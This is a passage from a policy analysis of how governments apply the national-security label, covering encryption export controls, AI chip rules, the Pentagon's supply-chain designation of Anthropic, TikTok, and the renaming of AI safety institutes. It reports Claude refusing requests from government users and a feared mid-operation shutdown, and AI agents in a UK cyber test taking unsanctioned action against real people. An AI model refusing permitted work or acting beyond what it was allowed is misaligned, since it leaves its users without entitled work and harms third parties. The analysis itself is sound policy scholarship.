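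The bans on drones and routers are better evidence that the security label is spreading, because they cover products from every foreign country. Commerce, by contrast, could act only against suppliers linked to an adversary, and it had to explain what that adversary could do. A router made in Germany poses no obvious risk of Chinese control. The government may have good reasons to want domestic factories, but those reasons have more to do with industrial policy than with the danger described in 2019. In 2026 the government also used a different supply chain power against an American company, Anthropic.

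### When encryption stopped being a munition

The best evidence that a government can withdraw the label comes from encryption. Until 1996 the US Munitions List, which covers tanks and missiles, also covered most software that could keep a message secret. Americans could use any encryption at home, but anyone who wanted to send it abroad needed a State Department licence, and officials counted posting the code on the internet as an export.

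From 1992 the government readily approved ordinary commercial software for export if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A key is the secret number that unlocks a message, and each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for a group of computers to try them all, as a French student did in eight days in 1995. To meet the limit, companies such as Netscape sold web browsers with 40-bit keys abroad, while their American versions used 128-bit keys, which have about 300 trillion trillion times as many possible values.

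The government's concern was genuine. The National Security Agency wanted to keep reading foreign communications, and the FBI feared that criminals would use encryption to defeat wiretaps. But foreign companies could sell strong encryption too, and by 1999 researchers had counted more than 800 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The controls were costing American companies sales while doing less and less to keep strong encryption from people abroad.

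Software companies, cryptographers and civil liberties groups lobbied against the rules. In 1996 a National Research Council committee concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm, and recommended looser controls. Most of its members had security clearances and had heard the classified arguments, and they reported that the public could debate the policy sensibly without knowing those arguments. By 1999 a majority of the House of Representatives had cosponsored a bill that would have removed most of the controls.

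Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, but the State Department told him he needed an arms export licence. He sued in 1995 with the support of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. In 1996 a federal judge ruled that the program's source code was speech under the First Amendment. She later held that the licensing system was unconstitutional because it let officials stop publication without a deadline for their decision or prompt court review.

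An appeals panel agreed by two votes to one in May 1999. The full court then decided to rehear the case, which cancelled the panel's decision, and the government changed its rules before the rehearing. Bernstein's case therefore put the government under pressure but produced no final ruling against it.

The government gave way in stages:

- **1996.** President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list of civilian goods with military uses. Companies could export 56-bit keys if they promised to build in a way for the authorities to recover them.
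- **1998.** The government dropped that condition for 56-bit products and let banks and some other businesses abroad use stronger ones. The same year, the Electronic Frontier Foundation built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days.
- **2000.** Companies could export most retail products with keys of any length after a single government review, except to a few countries under embargo.

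Encryption, which the government had licensed like a weapon, became an ordinary part of online shopping and banking. The Commerce Department still controls some encryption exports, and the FBI continues to ask for access to encrypted messages.

The old rules went on causing harm long after they ended. Web servers had kept support for the weak "export-grade" encryption so that they could still talk to old foreign browsers, and many administrators never turned it off. In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK, which worked as follows:

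1. A browser asks a website for a secure connection. An attacker on the same network alters the request so that it asks for export-grade encryption.
2. The server answers with a weak 512-bit key. Because of a programming error, the browser accepts it.
3. The attacker breaks the key, which took about seven hours and $100 of rented computing.
4. The attacker can now read and change what passes between the browser and the website. Many servers used the same weak key for long periods, so breaking it once exposed many connections.

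More than a third of the web servers that browsers trusted were open to the attack, including the one hosting the National Security Agency's website. Two months later, researchers described Logjam, a similar attack on another method of agreeing on encryption keys. It exploited a flaw in the design of the protocol, so even a correctly written browser was vulnerable. Officials had weakened encryption to help American intelligence, and that decision still made Americans less secure fifteen years after they relented.

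### The AI Diffusion Rule

A government can also abandon a measure while keeping the reasoning behind it. The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in its last week, in January 2025. The rule limited exports of advanced AI chips to most of the world. Eighteen close allies could buy them almost freely, most other countries faced caps on how much computing power they could import, and countries under American arms embargoes, including China, remained largely shut out. The rule also restricted exports of the most advanced closed AI models. It was meant to stop China from obtaining chips through third countries and to keep the most powerful AI systems in trusted places.

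In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule because the requirements would burden American companies and damage relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. Both objections are consistent with thinking that Chinese access to the chips is dangerous. On the same day, the Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's advanced AI chips anywhere in the world could violate American export controls.

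The formal repeal came only on 16 November 2026, in a rule that also added new controls. A note by the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), explains that since 2009 Commerce had not counted renting out computing power as an export. A Chinese company that could not legally import certain American chips could therefore still use them in a Malaysian data centre. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide such a customer with more computing power than roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips supply.

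Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also face extra licensing, because the government considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. This is the kind of evidence needed to support a claim that the threat is growing, although investigators have not yet proved the suspicion in court. In a statement published by the House Select Committee on the CCP, its chair, John Moolenaar, welcomed the rule as a way to close "dangerous export control loopholes".

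The government therefore dropped the old rule but kept its rationale. The change still matters to buyers, because a company in Poland or India no longer faces a national cap. The new rule narrows the controls by focusing on the customers and routes that worry officials most, but it also extends them to a service that Commerce had not previously restricted.

Decisions about security restrictions can also involve trade bargaining. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful but older chip, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue. The fee does not make the chip less useful to the Chinese military, though the administration could reply that such sales serve security by keeping Chinese companies dependent on American technology. But Trump treated restrictions on Megaspeed at least partly as a matter of diplomacy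 when he suggested in November 2026 that the commerce secretary might have delayed them to avoid a "blow up" with China.

### What makes reversal possible

Encryption controls ended although the agencies responsible for them had not changed their minds. Large American companies were losing money and could say so in public. Foreign products were on sale and students were breaking the weak keys, so anyone could see that the controls were failing. The National Research Council's committee had examined the secret arguments and found them insufficient, which made it harder for officials to claim that critics did not know enough to judge. Bernstein's lawsuit added the risk that a court would strike down the whole system.

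Few of these conditions apply to the newer measures. When the government blocks a Chinese investor, the main loser is a foreign company with no votes in Congress, and the American companies that later invest less may never connect their decision to the block. Bans on foreign cars and routers help some domestic manufacturers, which then have good reason to defend the bans. Outsiders also cannot test whether the forced sale of Grindr protected anyone, as they can test whether a 40-bit key is weak.

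Controls on AI chips and models are closer to the encryption case, because they cost American companies sales and foreign developers can offer alternatives. Nvidia opposed the Diffusion Rule, and the administration dropped it within four months. But chip controls may keep working for longer than encryption controls did, because only a few companies can make advanced chips, while anyone can copy encryption software at almost no cost.

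How easily a measure can be withdrawn also depends on its legal form. The Diffusion Rule was easy to withdraw because it was a regulation, which the next administration could decline to enforce. The emergency behind Commerce's supply chain powers expires every year unless the president renews it by issuing a short notice, as presidents of both parties have done. Congress has to act to stop them. By contrast, Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let investigators demand business records in terrorism and espionage cases, had an expiry date that only Congress could extend. In March 2020 lawmakers failed to agree on an extension, and the expanded power lapsed.

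## How courts review the label in the Anthropic and TikTok cases

Officials can withdraw a security measure, as they did with the export controls on encryption, but a company that cannot wait can challenge it in court. In January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market. In 2026 two federal courts reviewed the Pentagon's decision to treat the AI company Anthropic as a supply chain risk. They examined much the same events under different statutes and reached opposite results.

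### What a judge can ask

When the government relies on national security, a judge can still ask three things:

- **Does the statute cover the case?** Congress grants security powers in specific words. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, judges have had to decide for themselves what such words mean.
- **Does the record support the finding?** The court normally reads the documents that the agency had when it decided. It can set a decision aside as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency ignored an important part of the problem or contradicted its own evidence. Judges defer most on this point, because officials know more about foreign threats than they do.
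- **Did the government infringe constitutional rights?** The First Amendment protects speech, and the Fifth requires fair procedure. In 2010 the Supreme Court gave weight to the executive's factual judgments about terrorism, but wrote that security concerns "do not warrant abdication of the judicial role".

A judge who accepts the government's account of a danger will usually also reject the claim that officials acted out of spite.

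### The contract and the two refused uses

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon vetted the company for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret clearance, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms let military users analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive hacking with Claude, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

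In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with information about Americans. The Pentagon's spokesman said the department had no interest in either use, according to WFMD, a Maryland radio station. The dispute was therefore mainly about whether a supplier could set its own limits.

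On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Amodei three days to agree. He said that otherwise the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats Anthropic as too dangerous to use and the second treats it as essential.

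Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. Hegseth made the formal designations on 3 March, and the Pentagon then gave its departments 180 days to remove Claude.

### Two statutes, two courts

Hegseth relied on two laws. Section 3252 of Title 10, from 2010, lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems. Section 4713 of Title 41, from 2018, gives the heads of federal agencies a similar power over information technology more generally. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, describes the 2018 law as rarely used.

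A company can challenge a section 4713 designation only in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic challenged the other designation and the orders from Trump and Hegseth in a trial court in San Francisco.

The courts disagreed from the start. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the measures challenged in her court. She rejected "the Orwellian notion that an American company may be branded a potential adversary" for disagreeing with the government, as quoted in Axios' *Judge temporarily blocks Pentagon's ban on Anthropic*. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference with military technology during an active conflict, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s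 ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026).

The final rulings came a month apart:

| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
| Whose conduct it covers | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What counts as a risk | Covert sabotage or subversion | Manipulating or denying a function, whatever the motive |
| Evidence | "Slim", and at odds with the Pentagon's own conduct | "Ample support" |
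| Free speech | Unlawful retaliation for public criticism | A response to a contract term |
| Procedure | No proper notice before the penalties | Prompt notice and a fair chance to object |
| Deference | Owed, but no substitute for evidence | "More deference" on security assessments |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation stands |

### What counts as a supply chain risk

Section 3252 is aimed at adversaries who might sabotage a national security system, plant harmful functions in it or "otherwise subvert" it. Lin read this as describing hidden acts, such as planting malicious code. She held that a company openly insisting on a contract term does nothing like this, and that if such a company counted as an adversary, so could any supplier the secretary found difficult.

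The 2018 law uses broader words than the older one, such as "manipulate" instead of "subvert". Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. On that reading, neither word requires a bad motive. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes the majority's conclusion that the test is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". CCIA, a technology trade association that filed a brief supporting Anthropic, strongly criticises the ruling.

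Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on this point alone. She applied the same rules of interpretation, looked at the law's legislative history and concluded that Congress meant to stop "nefarious actors" who work by deception. Under the majority's definition, she wrote, a contractor that can enforce a limit the Pentagon considers unreasonable is a certainty, not just a risk. She had signalled her view in May, when she described the Pentagon's actions as "spectacular overreach", as Whitford (2026) reported in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly objects that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words indicated a different kind of threat.

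The two rulings do not strictly contradict each other on the law, because the statutes differ. A company that is not an adversary can still be "any person". Congress presumably chose the broader phrase for a reason, which gives the majority a textual argument that the government lacked in San Francisco.

The majority's reading is so broad that it could cover most commercial software, because most licences forbid some uses and each of those terms could "deny" the customer a function. The law still requires the Pentagon to find that excluding a supplier is necessary and that no milder measure would be enough. But if judges also defer heavily to those findings, very little stops an official from treating a supplier as a security threat because it bargained hard over terms.

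### Hidden access or built-in refusals

The Pentagon's case in San Francisco rested on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract. The Pentagon's own regulations require a risk assessment from a different official, the under secretary for intelligence. Michael's memo was dated 2 March, three days after Hegseth had announced the label.

The memo warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot reach, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new model before it is installed. The government offered nothing to rebut this. It argued instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version. Lin thought this danger applied to many other suppliers.

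Lin also found the government's behaviour inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close here" to a deal. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model.

The D.C. Circuit majority emphasised a different danger. Stanciuc (2026), in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority pointed to restrictions built into Claude that had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority also cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation overseas. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause an operation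 to fail.

This danger exists even without hidden access, because Anthropic trains Claude to avoid some kinds of harm, and a tendency to refuse can stay in the model after the company has handed it over. But there is little evidence that this tendency had harmed military work. The refusals that government lawyers cited repeatedly in San Francisco took place at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix them. The remedy for a refusal built into the model is to test the model on realistic military tasks and reject it if it fails, since a new contract clause would not have removed the refusal.

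### Retaliation and fair procedure

To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial reason for the government's actions. The government could then defend itself by showing it would have done the same anyway. Lin had unusually direct evidence: Trump had called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY", Hegseth had accused it of "arrogance", and Michael had written in his memo that the risk had grown partly because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Anthropic's limits had also been in place for two years without the Pentagon calling them a security risk.

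At the hearing, Lin asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment. The lawyer would not give a yes or no answer.

The D.C. Circuit majority found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a term the Pentagon considered essential, not because the company favours regulating AI. That explains well enough why the Pentagon would stop using Claude, but not why Hegseth told every military contractor to cut all commercial ties with Anthropic. The government's lawyers conceded that this order had no basis in statute. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the narrower designation, so it had less reason to consider what the wider campaign against Anthropic revealed about motive.

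On procedure, Lin relied on the D.C. Circuit's own decision of 18 August. That court held that the Pentagon should have shown Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, the unclassified evidence against it and let the company reply before labelling it a "Chinese military company". Lin saw no reason to give an American company less protection.

Section 4713 normally requires notice too, but it lets an agency act before giving notice when the need is urgent. According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), the Pentagon's lawyer told the D.C. Circuit in May that the department had to move quickly. Anthropic's lawyer answered that the department could have just stopped buying from the company. The six-month removal period makes the claim of urgency less convincing, although a military that already depends on a product may need that long to replace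 it.

### The government's best argument

*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) makes the Pentagon's case well. Thayer, of the conservative America First Policy Institute, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. Thayer agrees that the phrase "national security" cannot end judicial review, and that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier staying inside military systems while reserving control over lawful uses of its product.

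That arrangement creates difficulties for a commander. People can disagree in good faith about where foreign intelligence ends and surveillance of Americans begins, and they may have to decide during an operation. Michael said Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions to its limits, but that the Pentagon would have had to phone the company in real time to ask. The military also receives Claude inside other contractors' products, so declining to buy it directly would not remove it. Voters can remove a president who misuses force, but they have no vote on a company's usage policy. The majority wrote that it is "the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks.

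All this strongly supports the Pentagon's freedom to choose another supplier, which Lin's order leaves intact, but it gives weaker support to a finding designed for saboteurs. Lin noted that ordinary procurement rules already offer ways to keep a risky subcontractor out, and Michael did not explain in his memo why those would be inadequate. If they are inadequate, Congress could authorize the Pentagon to exclude products with unacceptable terms without calling their makers a security risk.

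The dispute continues. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported in August that the government was expected to appeal against Lin's ruling too. For now, civilian agencies may use Claude, but the Pentagon's exclusion of it stands.

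### TikTok and an act of Congress

Congress itself decided that TikTok was dangerous. In 2020, federal judges blocked Trump's attempt to ban the app under emergency powers because the emergency statute protects the exchange of information and personal communications. Congress removed that obstacle in April 2024 by passing the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act.

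The Act names TikTok and its Beijing-based owner, ByteDance. From 19 January 2025, it barred app stores and hosting companies from distributing or maintaining the app in the United States unless ByteDance sold it, with penalties of up to $5,000 per user. A sale counts only if the president finds that no foreign adversary controls the app and that the app has no operational relationship with ByteDance, including any cooperation on the algorithm that recommends videos. The president can apply the same rules to other large apps controlled from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

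The government gave two security reasons. The first was that TikTok collects data such as users' locations, contacts and private messages, and Chinese law could force ByteDance to hand it over. Chinese intelligence might then track federal employees or find material for blackmail. The second was that China could covertly change what Americans see on the app.

In *TikTok v. Garland*, decided on 17 January 2025, the Supreme Court relied only on the concern that China could obtain users' data. It assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied, and used intermediate scrutiny, which a law satisfies if it serves an important government interest unrelated to suppressing speech and does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. TikTok argued that China was unlikely to demand the data. The Court gave substantial weight to the government's prediction that it might, citing China's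 long record of collecting information about Americans and TikTok's 170 million users in the United States.

The fear of manipulation would have been harder to defend. The government had acknowledged having no specific intelligence that China had manipulated TikTok's content in the United States, and courts normally apply a much stricter test to laws aimed at content. The justices avoided the problem by finding that Congress would have passed the Act for its data concerns alone. Justice Neil Gorsuch approved of this, remarking that one person's covert manipulation is another's editorial discretion. He also welcomed the Court's refusal to consider classified evidence that TikTok's lawyers could not see.

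The ban hardly took effect. TikTok went offline in the United States for about half a day, and returned after Trump, who was about to take office, promised to delay enforcement. The Act allows only one 90-day extension, and only if a sale is well advanced, but Trump suspended enforcement for a year through a series of orders. His attorney general, Pam Bondi, assured companies such as Apple and Google that they would face no penalties. She justified not enforcing this national security law by arguing that an abrupt shutdown would interfere with the president's national security duties.

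In January 2026 TikTok's American business passed to a joint venture. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, each own 15 per cent. ByteDance kept 19.9 per cent, just under the Act's 20 per cent limit, and licenses its algorithm to the venture, which retrains it on American data. The licence looks much like the cooperation that Congress wanted to end, but under the Act the president decides whether a sale qualifies.

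The year of delay shows that the government could tolerate the risk while it negotiated, which it had told the courts it could not safely do. The danger may still have been real, because successful espionage may leave no public trace.

### Whether a privacy law would have met the data concern

The United States has no general privacy law, and a bill to create one stalled in 2024. As in the Grindr case, limits on what apps collect, keep and sell would have left less for any intelligence service to take, whoever owned the app. Alongside the TikTok Act, Congress passed a narrower measure that bars brokers from selling sensitive data to companies controlled by foreign adversaries.

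A privacy law would have worked less well, because China could secretly order ByteDance to break American law, and a fine imposed years later would not recover the data. TikTok had offered to store American data with Oracle under U.S. government supervision, but officials doubted that anyone could check TikTok's compliance. Oracle estimated that reviewing the app's roughly two billion lines of source code would take three years.

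Europe's experience supports both sides. In May 2025 Ireland's data protection regulator fined TikTok €530 million for transferring European users' data to China, and ordered it to make the transfers lawful or stop them. The regulator did not have to make a finding about national security. But its inquiry took more than three years, and TikTok told the regulator throughout that it did not store European data on Chinese servers, then admitted in April 2025 that it had stored some there.

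A privacy law would therefore have dealt with most of the harm to ordinary users and part of the danger to the state. The remaining concern, that the owner must obey Beijing, is a reason to change who controls the app, but it doesn't explain why Congress did only that and left American companies free to collect much of the same information.

### What constrained the government

In both disputes, the government's success depended heavily on the wording of the statute. Courts blocked Trump's ban on TikTok under a statute that protected communications, but upheld a ban after Congress passed a law that named the app. Lin could hold the Pentagon to the word "adversary" in the statute she applied, but the 2018 law doesn't contain that word. Judges are reluctant to add limits of their own, so lawmakers who want courts to police the label need to define the threat narrowly and require evidence of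 it.

The courts had enough open material to examine the government's reasoning despite the secrecy. The Supreme Court decided the TikTok case without the classified evidence. In the Anthropic case in San Francisco, the Pentagon filed its whole administrative record in public, and Lin's doubts arose from what that record contained.

Courts were much less able to control timing and the choice of powers. The Pentagon wrote its justification and made the designation within two working days of Hegseth's announcement. The final rulings took about six months, and customers had begun to reconsider their contracts long before then. Anthropic also had to defeat both designations to get back into military systems, because either one was enough to keep it out.

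## Whether security concerns displace other risk assessment

Lawsuits show how officials use security powers, but seldom what other work they drop as a result. Critics fear that once security takes priority, governments will neglect domain-specific risk assessment, the practice of judging a harm by the standards and evidence of its own field. An employment regulator does this when it checks hiring software for discrimination.

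We can test whether security concerns displace other risk assessment by checking whether a government has moved staff, money, legal duties or published tests away from harms such as discrimination, consumer injury or unreliable products because it gave security priority. A new name alone doesn't show displacement, and neither does a drop in testing that budget cuts or a change of government would explain. It also matters whether another body takes over the work, since the harm then still gets assessed.

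### Britain drops "safety" from the name

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) listed four subjects for early tests: misuse, effects on society, the strength of safeguards, and loss of human control. Effects on society included biased outputs and systemic discrimination.

The institute did some of that work. Three months later, the AI Safety Institute (2024) described a test in which a language model gave career advice to invented teenagers. When told that a teenager interested in French and history had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93 per cent of the time. When told that the parents were less affluent, it did so only 13 per cent of the time and usually suggested becoming a historian instead.

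In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". The institute also gained a team on criminal misuse. But Kyle also said its work "won't change". In a ministerial statement, the UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), he said the new name reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on".

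That is hard to reconcile with the 2023 plan, but it fairly describes the institute's later work. In May 2024, nine months before its name changed, the institute published test results on cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, AI agents and safeguards, and its summary did not mention bias.

The table compares the original plan with the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* (May 2025) and posts on the institute's blog up to October 2026.

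| Subject | 2023 plan | 2025 agenda | Examples published after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks and weapons | Included | Included | Tests of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 |
| Loss of control | Included | Included | Tests for self-replication and sabotage |
| Manipulation and persuasion | Included | Included | A large study of AI persuasion in *Science* |
| Wider effects on society | Included | Included | Studies of AI advice to voters and of productivity at work |
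| Fraud and other crime | Partly included | Included, with its own team | A method for testing help with fraud |
| Bias and discrimination | Included, and tested | Not among the six named risk areas | No post with either word in its title |

Work on bias is the only clear loss, and it seems to have faded before the AI Security Institute changed its name. Other research on society continued. The institute set up a team on societal resilience, citing harms that involve no foreign enemy, such as chatbots that influence young people towards self-harm and AI tools that undermine learning in schools.

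Critics had expected the government institute to narrow its work more than it did. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* that he was "deeply concerned". The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) compared studying only misuse to worrying about who is flying an aeroplane while ignoring whether the aeroplane is safe. But the government institute kept studying systems that go wrong without being misused. In 2026 it disclosed that AI agents in one of its own cyber tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, and it later investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had behaved that way.

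Kyle (2025) replied in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee that his department dealt with bias elsewhere. He named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a grant competition, and the department's work on AI assurance. The competition dated from 2023 and offered about £400,000, mostly for tools in particular sectors such as health care and recruitment. This work was useful, but it already existed and did not replace government tests of the leading models.

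### From the US AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The American institute also dates from November 2023. The Commerce Department originally wanted it to develop standards for testing AI models and authenticating AI-generated content, and to help researchers address the technology's known effects. In practice, its most prominent tests were already about security. In November 2024, it and its British counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for biological, cyber and software development abilities and for the strength of its safeguards, but not for discrimination.

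In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reorganised the American institute and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists six tasks for the center: helping to write voluntary standards, testing for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", comparing American and foreign systems, looking for hidden functions in adversaries' models, coordinating with other agencies, and resisting burdensome regulation abroad. The list does not include discrimination or consumer injury.

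Lutnick complained that officials had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security"; he did not justify the change by arguing that security should come first. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, sees a turn towards innovation, speed and global competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, sees the same core mission under a new name. Carvao's reading fits the centre's stated aims better, but MacKenzie's is a better fit for its tests. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses the centre, put AI adoption throughout the economy first among the centre's focus areas.

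Politics was also a factor. *Wired* reported in March 2025, before the name changed, that NIST had removed "AI fairness" from its instructions to partner organisations and asked them to reduce "ideological bias". Some testing for slant continued where an adversary was involved. In September 2025, CAISI measured how often models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated misleading Chinese government narratives.

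By October 2026 the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but little else had changed. NIST's page of that name lists six tasks nearly identical to those of 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

The more important change was in what the public could read. In June 2026 the administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). In November the Associated Press found that the centre had stopped publishing its research, had no permanent leader, and had been asked to report informally to the White House. The story, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), put the centre's funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's.

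Some public work continued. Assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, came out that summer. In October the company Scale published a test of chemistry risks it had produced with the centre (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). In November the centre asked for public comments on draft guidance (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). Meanwhile NIST started a programme to compare how well AI performs in quantum science, genomics and public safety (Bennet, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*, 2026).

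If the reports about June are right, the security label reduced public knowledge even of security risks. A hospital deciding whether to rely on an American model would have lost an independent account of what that model can do, even if the tests continued in private.

### What the EU AI Act leaves out

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 does not cover systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is a government agency or a private contractor. It does cover a product that a company sells for both civilian and military use. The Act treats ordinary policing as separate from national security, so it also applies if a police force borrows an intelligence service's system, even temporarily.

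Suppose a company makes facial recognition software that searches recorded video. If the police want to use it, the Act's rules for high-risk systems require the company to:

- manage the system's risks throughout its life, and check the training data for bias
- keep technical documentation and make the system record its activity
- design it so that people can oversee it, and show that it is accurate, robust and secure
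- complete a conformity assessment before sale, and report serious incidents afterwards

The police would also have to assess the software's effect on fundamental rights before using it. If the company made the same software solely for an intelligence service, neither these duties nor the Act's bans on practices such as social scoring would apply. The European Convention on Human Rights and national law would still apply, but they don't generally require the same technical checks in advance.

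The EU AI Act's exclusion of national security systems leaves a gap in risk assessment, but it has not clearly displaced any assessment. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, and the Act did not remove any earlier EU duty to test these systems. Security concerns would displace other assessment if a government reclassified a policing system as a national security system to escape the Act's rules. Outsiders would struggle to detect this because excluded systems do not have to appear in the Act's database.

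### How safety engineers decide what is safe enough

Security concerns can also displace other risk assessment within a security institution, if it still assesses a product's safety but accepts more danger than before. People can notice this only if someone has already written down how much danger was acceptable.

Safety engineers separate two questions: how much risk people will tolerate, and whether a particular system stays within that limit. Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer, helped to develop this approach. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in daily life, and a far lower target for designers. He thought that in a democracy technical experts should calculate the risks and society should choose the limit.

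Engineers can turn a limit on risk into a requirement for a component. Suppose a plant's pressure rises dangerously once a year, and society will tolerate an explosion no more than once in 5,000 years. The automatic shutdown may then fail at most once in every 5,000 times it is needed, or 0.02 per cent of the time. That requirement falls in the second-highest of four standard grades, known as safety integrity levels.

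The American military's standard for system safety, MIL-STD-882, uses a table instead of a single number. Engineers identify each hazard and estimate how severe an accident would be and how likely it is over the life of the system. "Catastrophic" covers a death, a permanent total disability or a loss of at least $10 million. The 2012 edition, MIL-STD-882E, combines the two estimates like this:

| Likelihood | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
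|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Engineers must try to design a hazard out before they rely on safety devices, and only then turn to warnings and training. An official must then accept the remaining risk before the system exposes anyone to it. Under Pentagon rules, a programme manager can accept a medium risk, but a high one needs approval from a top acquisition official.

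Errors in a targeting aid, for example, could kill friendly troops. If engineers can show that the chance of this over the system's life is 1 in 10,000, the likelihood is "remote" and the risk is serious. If they can only support an estimate of 1 in 200, the likelihood is "occasional" and the risk is high, so someone more senior makes the decision.

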